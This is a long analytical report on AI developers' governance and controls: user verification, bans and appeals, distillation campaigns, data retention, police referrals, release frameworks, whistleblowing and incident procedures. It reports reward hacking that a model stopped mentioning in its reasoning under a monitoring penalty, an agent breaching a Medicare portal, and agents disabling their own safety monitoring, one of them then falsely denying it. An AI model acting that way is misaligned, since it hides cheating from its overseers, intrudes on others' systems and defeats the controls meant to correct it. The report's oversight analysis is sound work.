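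Scale makes this worse. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million of them had submitted documents and the check had wrongly rejected 1%, two million eligible people would have lost access, and Anthropic would have held immigration records on all 200 million. Banks have had decades to develop KYC but are only now facing a similar question. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed changes concerning immigration status, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), but they apply to the beneficial owners of business accounts, a far smaller group than chatbot users.

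The criticism is stronger for Mythos 5. Only Glasswing partners, which Anthropic had chosen, had that model. Many were large organisations that could have said which of their security staff were citizens or permanent residents. American defence contractors routinely keep such records, and employers that sponsor certain skilled workers must certify whether those workers need an export licence to see controlled technology. Anthropic could have asked each partner to keep a list of eligible users and cut off everyone else's access on request, without collecting passports. Restoring the model to any of them still took two weeks, although negotiations with the government may explain more of that delay than missing records do.

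Even perfect customer records would have done little to reduce the danger that Lutnick described. The Amazon researchers' technique would have worked equally well for an American, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit an American or steal one's account. The new classifier blocks the technique for all users. Commerce lifted the order without publicly requiring nationality checks, which suggests that it cared more about the bypass than about Anthropic's customer records. It may also have concluded that a long shutdown of a popular American product would be too damaging.

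A developer would have much less excuse if the next order concerned corporate ownership. Suppose Commerce applied the test in its November rule to models and barred companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Anthropic already forbids sales to most of these companies, so it should be able to list the business customers it has checked and their owners. It could apply the order to those customers within hours, and would have to suspend only the companies whose owners it had never identified.

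## What happens after a customer is admitted?

Developers keep monitoring accounts after sign-up, because a customer who passed every check can still misuse the model or have their password stolen by someone who will. Software flags suspicious activity, and people review some of the flags. The company may then warn, restrict or ban the user, who can appeal. In a few cases the company also alerts other AI companies or the police.

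### From flag to ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles users who may be planning violence. Software flags conversations using classifiers, blocklists, AI models that reason about a conversation, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange in light of the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer study. If the offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

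Anthropic can ban users for reasons including repeated misuse, breach of its terms, and opening an account from an unsupported country. Users can appeal through a form, but only by logging in with the banned account. Consumers banned for misuse can still export their data. OpenAI also reviews appeals. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also lets users take some decisions about services such as ChatGPT to out-of-court dispute settlement.

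### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes its ban totals every six months. It counted 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and fewer in the next half-year (Anthropic, August 2025 update). The number then doubled (Anthropic, page for late 2025) and later rose to 11.4 million (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans per 100 appeals |
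|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 3 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11 |

Anthropic's bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold in the last six months, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain why. It may have banned more people by mistake or become more willing to admit mistakes. Only 0.4% of bans were overturned, but this figure doesn't measure the error rate because most banned users never appeal. Someone who ran 500 fake accounts has little reason to appeal, and a student banned by mistake may switch to ChatGPT instead.

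Anthropic's staff cannot have reviewed all 11.4 million banned accounts one by one. At ten minutes each, that would take 1.9 million hours. About 1,900 people, more than a third of the company's September headcount, would have to work full time for half a year. Most of the bans were therefore probably automatic or covered whole networks of linked accounts at once. Reviewing the appeals at the same rate would occupy about 66 people.

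OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for bans or appeals. For the same six months, it lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. Anthropic made 15,079, mostly after hash matching. OpenAI publishes separate tables on its moderation in the EU, but they are hard to convert into a number of banned users. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions, and that the company records warnings under "suspension".

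Both companies also publish threat reports, which describe selected cases in detail. OpenAI's February 2026 report covered bans on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers, and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Such reports help other defenders recognise the same schemes, but they don't show how much misuse a company misses, because it can only report the cases it caught.

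### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a developer has a million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 90 accounts correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so only about 8% of its flags would be right. Most would be wrong because honest accounts outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to one.

Detecting all 100 malicious accounts would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. The developer can also run the same detector only on a riskier group. If that group were 10,000 accounts with some link to earlier bans, and it included all 100 malicious accounts, the detector would produce 90 correct flags and about 10 false ones.

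The false flags take up most of the reviewers' time. At half an hour each, 1,090 flags take 545 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of one person's work. At the same rates, 200 million accounts would produce 218,000 flags, and clearing them in a month would take about 680 reviewers. A reviewer who correctly dismisses eleven flags out of twelve may also start to expect the twelfth to be harmless.

A developer could save this labour by banning every flagged account automatically, but it would then ban 1,000 innocent customers to stop 90 malicious ones. If half of the innocent customers and a fifth of the malicious ones appealed, 97% of the appeals would be justified. If a person instead reviewed each flag first, clearing 95% of the innocent accounts and confirming 90% of the malicious ones, the developer would ban 81 malicious customers and 50 innocent ones. That is far better, but at the same appeal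 rates, about 60% of the appeals would still be justified. Appeals should go to someone who had no part in the original decision, for the same reason that the second approver of a high-risk account should come from another team.

Anthropic overturned only 11 bans per 100 appeals, which suggests that its bans are more accurate than the ones in this example. That is plausible if most of the 11.4 million banned accounts were crude fakes, which are numerous and easy to recognise. But the low rate could also mean that the appeals team rejects too many valid appeals. Even if most bans are correct, the error rate could be high for rarer offences such as planning violence. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing bans, appeals and reversals for each type of violation.

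### The campaign to copy Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying Claude's abilities through distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000. MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted Claude's coding and use of software tools, while DeepSeek targeted its ability to reason, grade answers, and respond to politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

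Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence from network addresses and data attached to the requests. In some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

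None of the three laboratories had replied publicly or answered press enquiries when TechInformed published its account. Anthropic did not release the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. It also has an interest in the story, since it competes with these laboratories and used the case to argue for export controls. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate method and notes that developers routinely use it on their own models. Its complaint is strongest on the fake accounts and the broken country rules, because those objections hold whether or not distillation counts as theft.

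The campaigns made 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts. That many accounts implies that Anthropic's sign-up checks did very little to make accounts scarce. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. Checking each account more carefully after sign-up might not have helped much either, because the average was only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic found the campaigns partly by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods and timing.

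Anthropic responded by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Two months later, it began asking some users for identity documents. Demanding a document for every account would have made the campaign more expensive, but perhaps not expensive enough to stop it. At a black-market price of $50 per verified account, 24,000 accounts would have cost $1.2 million, or less than 8 cents per exchange. Document checks would help more if they forced the laboratories to use fewer accounts. With 240 accounts instead of 24,000, each would have carried about 67,000 exchanges, which is much harder to overlook.

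Anthropic also shares technical indicators of such campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. This makes it harder for a banned group to start again with a competitor. But a mistake can also spread from one company to the next, and an innocent customer may not know where to appeal.

Resold access can hide other kinds of misuse too. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop). The NCSC said attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A developer that traces an attack to a reseller can ban the reseller's account, but the attacker can buy access from another reseller. Attackers who run an open model on their own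 computers may have no account to ban.

The warning is therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic or OpenAI would achieve through better monitoring, particularly as neither CyberScoop nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, gives the share of attacks that used resold access. The NCSC put more weight on the victims' defences, saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

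### Thirty days of stored conversations

A developer can compare requests over time only if it stores them. Before June 2026, some business customers used Claude under "zero data retention", meaning Anthropic did not keep their conversations. Anthropic ended this option by default for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, arguing that espionage and extortion campaigns may become visible only across many requests. The change now also covers their successors, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), requests and answers stay in storage for 30 days, even when the customer uses a cloud provider. Little changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

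By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in some circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic keeps data for more than 30 days only if its systems have flagged it or the law requires it. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* reported a two-year limit for flagged material.

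Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 almost immediately, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* explained that Microsoft worried a flag could expose its customers' data or its own plans to a rival company. The base-rate example suggests that this worry is reasonable, because if eleven flags in twelve are false, most of what reviewers may read and Anthropic may keep for two years belongs to customers who have done nothing wrong.

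*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that many banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because of privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Some work under rules about who may see legally privileged documents or unpublished financial information. Others would have had to notify all their customers that another company now held the customers' data.

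Less than three months after the policy began, Anthropic offered an alternative that it had designed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes how the customer stores the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, while Anthropic's software scans the data and sends any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI had announced a comparable scheme, Private Safety Processing, in August. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications. Classifiers still check those requests as they arrive, and the 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

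This arrangement should work well against a thief with a stolen password or an employee who misuses the model, because the customer wants to catch both. It works badly if the customer itself is the wrongdoer, since the customer receives the flags about its own conduct. Anthropic can reduce this risk by offering the system only to companies whose owners it has checked. Anthropic found the copying campaigns partly by linking accounts that belonged to different customers, and it has not explained whether its software can still do this once each customer stores its own data.

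### When should a developer call the police?

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user for misuse connected with violence and did not tell the police. Canadian police say the same person, then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)).

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had flagged the account, and human reviewers had considered whether to refer it to the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's threshold required. O'Leary wrote that the company had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account, which its system for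 catching banned users had missed.

Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for calling the police "several months" earlier. OpenAI therefore seems to have changed its threshold when it could still have looked at the June case again before the shooting. O'Leary's letter doesn't mention a review of older bans. When a company lowers its threshold for calling the police, it should recheck serious cases it recently decided under the old one. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but the police could have combined it with whatever else they knew about the person.

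OpenAI's published threshold for referring users to the police has changed less than its practice. In 2025 the company wrote that it "may" refer cases with "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism). Since April 2026 it has said that it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't stated a target, method or time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. But the Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after OpenAI banned the attacker's account, which is not imminent in the ordinary sense. If OpenAI would now refer that account, its reviewers must interpret "imminent" loosely, and outsiders cannot tell how loosely.

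OpenAI treats suicidal users differently. It directs them to helplines and, to respect their privacy, does not automatically report them to the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. Anthropic's transparency page describes the company's reports of child sexual abuse but gives no threshold for reporting a user who may be violent. This comparison does not cover Google, Meta or xAI.

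AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) notes that AI companies have no clear legal duty to report planned violence, and cites a Wall Street Journal story about OpenAI employees who thought the company was reporting too little. OpenAI has a separate policy for requests from the authorities, which requires valid legal process or an emergency that threatens death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Its transparency page does not count the referrals OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

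Many users would prefer fewer referrals. Al-Sibai described their anger when they learned in 2025 that OpenAI scanned conversations and might report them to the police. People use chatbots to write crime fiction, vent about a former partner or describe thoughts that frighten them, and reviewers cannot always tell these apart from real plans. If users expect the police to read such conversations, some who need help will stop asking for it. An unnecessary police visit can also be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and in some countries the police are a threat to the user.

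The base-rate problem is also worse here because people who plan a massacre are extremely rare. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, ten of them are planning an attack, and the whole process, including human review, identifies nine. If it also wrongly refers one innocent user in 100,000, the police receive about 1,000 false reports along with the nine correct ones. For half of the referrals to be correct, the developer could wrongly refer only about one user in 11 million.

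These numbers are a strong reason not to refer everyone who writes something violent, but a weaker reason not to refer the few users whom trained reviewers have already banned because they seemed to intend real violence, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. For that group, OpenAI was probably right to stop requiring an explicit target and date. It should also drop "imminent" from its published threshold if its reviewers no longer apply it strictly. It should publish how many users it refers and how many of those referrals the police found useful.

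## What written procedures govern releases, staff and incidents?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one triggers. These frameworks are the closest public equivalent to a release procedure. Anthropic also publishes rules for employees who think the company has broken its framework. Much less is public about how developers handle incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into someone else's computer. One such break-in happened in June 2026, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

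An auditor reading a safety framework would want to know who does the work, who signs off, who can refuse, and what record is kept. She would ask much the same about the two-approver rule for high-risk accounts.

### One release decision at three companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the dangers of the company's models and draft a Risk Report, which other staff criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans to build or release models can go ahead. They then send the report, their decision and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

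The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already create. Requiring the extra approval in this case makes sense, because a company could use that argument to justify almost any release.

These steps apply to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, and not to each new model. The first report under the current system was published in February 2026 and is about a hundred pages long. For a model released between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The RSO also approves "relevant" release decisions, but the policy does not define "relevant" or specify what happens if the RSO and the chief executive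 disagree. An auditor would need Anthropic's internal procedures to test the approval of a particular model.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Some of the people behind this process have since moved. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups. That need not weaken the tests, but any step a procedure assigned to the old team had nobody assigned to it until the procedure was rewritten.

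Google issued the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research and harmful manipulation, and takes an exploratory approach to models that pursue the wrong goals. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached a danger threshold could not go on general release until an internal governance body found the safety argument adequate.

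Google announced its latest large release before it published the model's safety report. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) described the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and he announced its general release on 13 October. Google published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that same day, covering misuse, loss of control, safeguards and tests by outside organisations. Anyone at Google who wanted to stop the release in early October would have had to delay a product that the company had already promised. Google may well have finished its tests before the announcement, and it could show this by publishing the date it approved the release.

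| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | In-house experts, with outside testers where appropriate | Safety staff; the Preparedness team's duties have moved to other groups | Its own staff and outside organisations |
| Who approves | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (2025 version) | An internal governance body (2025 version) |
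| Who else can stop a release | Board and Trust, if the case depends on marginal risk | Board | No one named |
| Public record | A system card of test results for each new model family; a Risk Report every three to six months | A system card | A safety report on the model |
| Promised or assigned, but without published steps | "Regular" internal reviews of compliance, with no stated interval or reviewer | The work of the dissolved team | How the governance body reaches and records its decision |

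Anthropic's testers cannot block a release, but their written objections go to the board even if executives overrule them. This is a protection because an executive who ignores a warning cannot easily deny having received it.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, announced the pause in an essay. The RSP allows Anthropic to pause at any time but requires a delay only in two scenarios that depend on what competitors are doing. For any other pause, it sets no test for when releases may resume.

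### How a revision can loosen a control

An auditor compares what a company did with the rule in force at the time, so conduct that would have broken the old rule passes if the company changes it first.

Anthropic had promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months, but in 2024 it finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) disclosed the delay in its public log of policy changes and explained that it had extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. This reason is fair, since the delay probably did no harm and a careful test twice a year may find more than a hurried one every quarter. But the change also lets Anthropic go twice as long between tests without breaking any rule.

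The February 2026 rewrite went much further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first RSP committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time. Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a step towards more transparency and accountability, and argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the careless ones set the pace.

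The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Anthropic makes a serious argument about whether pausing alone would make the world safer, but that argument does not answer this objection. The competitive pressure Anthropic describes was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause provides little assurance if the company can withdraw it once it becomes hard to keep.

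Changes to definitions are easier to miss. One of the RSP's thresholds covers AI that can replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the acceleration test is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at the old rate, the resulting doubling does not meet the acceleration test.

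Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress is not a sign of that. However, the RSP uses the same threshold to decide when outside experts must review a Risk Report. Unless the Trust requests an outside review, one is compulsory only if the report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A narrow reading of the threshold therefore also delays when a review becomes compulsory, which Anthropic's summary of the change does not mention.

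The July version also reduced who must see the complete Risk Report from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees, less than 4% of Anthropic's September headcount. Anthropic cited its growth as one reason for limiting sensitive details to fewer people. But the RSP relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much. Two hundred readers may be enough if they include the company's sharpest critics, but the policy does not specify who chooses them.

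Some revisions tighten the controls. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. The board must approve every change after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes most new versions with the changes marked. The text changed about once a month in the spring, but Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on 2 December.

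Timing is the weak point in how Anthropic revises its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both propose changes and approve Risk Reports. If Anthropic gave 30 days' notice and judged any release already under review by the old version, it could keep its flexibility and remove most of the suspicion that it changes the policy to suit a release. OpenAI has less need to revise its 2025 framework, which already allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided that it acknowledges this publicly.

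A revision can also drop a promise. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". The current list of governance commitments omits this. Anthropic covers its obligations under California law in a separate document, and it may well have such procedures. But if it had none, an employee could no longer report their absence as a breach of that commitment.

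### Reporting a breach from inside

Anthropic had an internal policy for such reports by 2024. Readers of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* asked the company to publish it, and one suggested that an outside auditor could at least assess it. Anthropic published its policy on noncompliance and retaliation in December 2025.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, pointed out that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the RSP. Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under policies it had not made public. The policy is open to employees and board members, and seemingly to research partners and the organisations that test Anthropic's models. They can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside company. Each person who reports gets a password to return to the case, so investigators can ask them questions without learning their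 name.

Staff can choose who receives a report, and the options include the RSO and at least one executive who does not answer to the RSO. A complaint about the RSO must also reach a board member. The RSP requires Anthropic to investigate promptly, correct what it finds, keep a record and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the investigators rejected. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

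The quarterly update is probably the best part of this design, because executives cannot keep a complaint from the board by rejecting it. The main weakness is that the RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases under it and receives complaints that it has been broken. Segregation of duties exists to prevent this kind of overlap. An employee who thinks the RSO wrongly approved a model can go to someone else, but no deadline defines "promptly", so nobody can show that an investigation is late.

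The channel also covers less when the framework makes fewer firm commitments. Anthropic describes its safety goals as public targets, not hard commitments, so missing one is not a breach, although failing to report the miss would be. It can be hard to tell whether a breach has occurred. For example, the RSP promises a public roadmap with plans for security, alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), safeguards and policy. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, noticed that the roadmap had no current goal for alignment. Anthropic may have met an earlier goal and not yet replaced it, or it may have broken the policy. Since February 2026, employees who are unsure have been able to ask informally before filing a report.

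In August 2025, Anthropic listed an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for general safety concerns, alongside the anonymous channel.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, is broader than Anthropic's because it covers suspected violations of law and of company policy in general. It also includes an anonymous hotline. Google employees can use the helpline in the company's general code of conduct, but Google does not appear to have published a separate channel for breaches of its Frontier Safety Framework.

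### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company's claim that a "thorough investigation" preceded the dismissals. OpenAI did not say what the information was.

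Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Korbak said the company told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In an open letter, the researchers wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

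Both accounts could be largely true. A researcher whose job is to brief an outside investigator can still share something he should not have, and a company can enforce a real confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose work embarrasses it. OpenAI could settle much of this dispute with a written procedure for dealing with outside evaluators that lists what staff may share freely, names the person who clears everything else, and requires a log of each disclosure. If it already has such a procedure, the log should show whether Korbak had clearance.

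OpenAI had also dismissed two safety researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Two episodes are weak evidence of retaliation, because safety researchers handle many secrets and some will presumably mishandle them. But the remaining staff have learned that sharing information can get them fired, and they may not know what they are allowed to share. Cautious employees would therefore tell evaluators less, even if every dismissal was justified.

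Anthropic's policy would not clearly protect someone in Korbak's position. It covers people who report a breach of the RSP, and a researcher who answers an evaluator's questions may not have reported anything. A better safeguard would be for a board member to review the dismissal of any employee who has recently filed a safety concern or worked with an outside investigator.

### Missing procedures and ignored ones

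After a failure, a company needs to know whether it already had a rule against what happened. If it had none, it needs to write one. If people broke an existing rule, the company needs to find out why, because restating the rule will not help. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 clearly broke a rule, since the rule set a numerical time limit. With more recent failures, it is harder to tell whether a rule was broken or missing.

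Google's case concerns "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score in training through an unintended shortcut. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch such shortcuts. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may simply learn to stop mentioning the shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied such a penalty.

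Cheng reproduced the results from Google's safety report. The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the cheating got worse. In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning, presumably from the system that assigned the penalty, and the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

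Google says its practice is not to penalise a model's reasoning. If it had this rule before the accident, the rule was sound but nothing in the software enforced it. If Google adopted the rule afterwards, it had no such procedure at the time. Hiding the reasoning is a preventive control that enforces the rule, because the grader cannot penalise text it never receives. An automatic check of each run's settings would be a useful detective control. Google measured the damage and published it even though no customer had used the model, and other developers can now check their own training for the same mistake.

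Information Age (2026) reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The agent's permissions failed first, since it got into a system it had no right to enter. The next failure depends on when OpenAI found out. If OpenAI knew in June, either it had no rule about telling victims or somebody ignored the rule. If it discovered the breach only in September, the problem was in its logs or in how it searched them, and a rule about telling victims would not have made the notice any earlier. Incident reports should therefore give the dates of the event, the discovery and the notice.

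The small effects do not excuse a delay. OpenAI could see what its agent did, but only the portal's operators could check what else had happened on their side, and they could not start until they knew about the incident. OpenAI is stricter with customers who have access to its biology models, requiring them to report suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Later that month, OpenAI described two more, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026). In both, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. An agent should not be able to change its own monitoring without a person's approval, however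 it interprets an instruction. Because an agent may also misreport what it did, the developer must keep logs where the agent cannot alter them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these cases, but months-old reports are of limited use to other companies that run similar agents.

### What a complete incident procedure contains

Suppose a developer's AI agent finds a password overnight and uses it to enter a hospital's booking system. The engineer on duty has never dealt with such a case. The table shows what the developer should have written down in advance.

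| Step | What the procedure must settle | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Which events count, with examples that include near misses and harmless intrusions | Time of discovery, and who or what raised the alarm |
| Contain | Who can shut down the agent and cancel its passwords without asking the product team, and who stands in for that person | Each action and its time |
| Preserve | Which logs to copy before anyone restarts the system, and where to keep them | A copy that neither the agent nor its team can alter |
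| Notify | Who tells the hospital, the regulators and the board, and how soon after discovery | The messages, and a signed reason for any delay |
| Investigate | Who leads the inquiry from outside the team that ran the agent, and what staff may tell outside experts | Findings, including whether a rule was missing, broken or badly designed |
| Correct | Who must fix the fault and by when, and who searches for it elsewhere | Proof from someone outside the team that the fix works |
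| Publish | What the public learns, and when | A report with the dates of the event, discovery and notice |

A company is most likely to hesitate over notifying the affected organization, because its lawyers will want to know more first and its engineers will expect to have a fuller picture within days. The procedure should therefore require a short first notice within 24 hours of discovery. This notice can include little more than what the agent entered, when, and whom to call, with details to follow. State laws set their own deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators, but those reports don't help an affected organization, such as a hospital, check its records.

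Correcting a problem should include reviewing old cases. If a developer finds that its agents can use stray passwords, it should search earlier logs for other victims. Similarly, OpenAI should have rechecked old bans when it lowered its threshold for calling the police.

The developer also has to rehearse the procedure, because many engineers at a fast-growing company may have joined after the last real incident, and the person the procedure names may have changed jobs. Twice a year, someone could simulate a break-in during a night shift, without warning, and time how long the engineer on duty takes to stop the agent and find the hospital's phone number.

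## Which financial controls must a developer have before and after it sells shares to the public?

Before selling shares to the public, an American developer must show investors audited accounts, but it does not have to prove that the financial controls behind them work. Afterwards, those controls are tested more strictly than most other internal controls at an AI company. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every annual and quarterly report. From the second annual report onwards, management must also publish an assessment of the financial controls, and at a larger company an outside auditor must give its own opinion of them.

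### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign a statement with each annual and quarterly report. They confirm that they have read the report, that they know of no material falsehood in it, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also confirm that they have told the auditor and the board's audit committee about serious flaws in the financial controls and any fraud by managers. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

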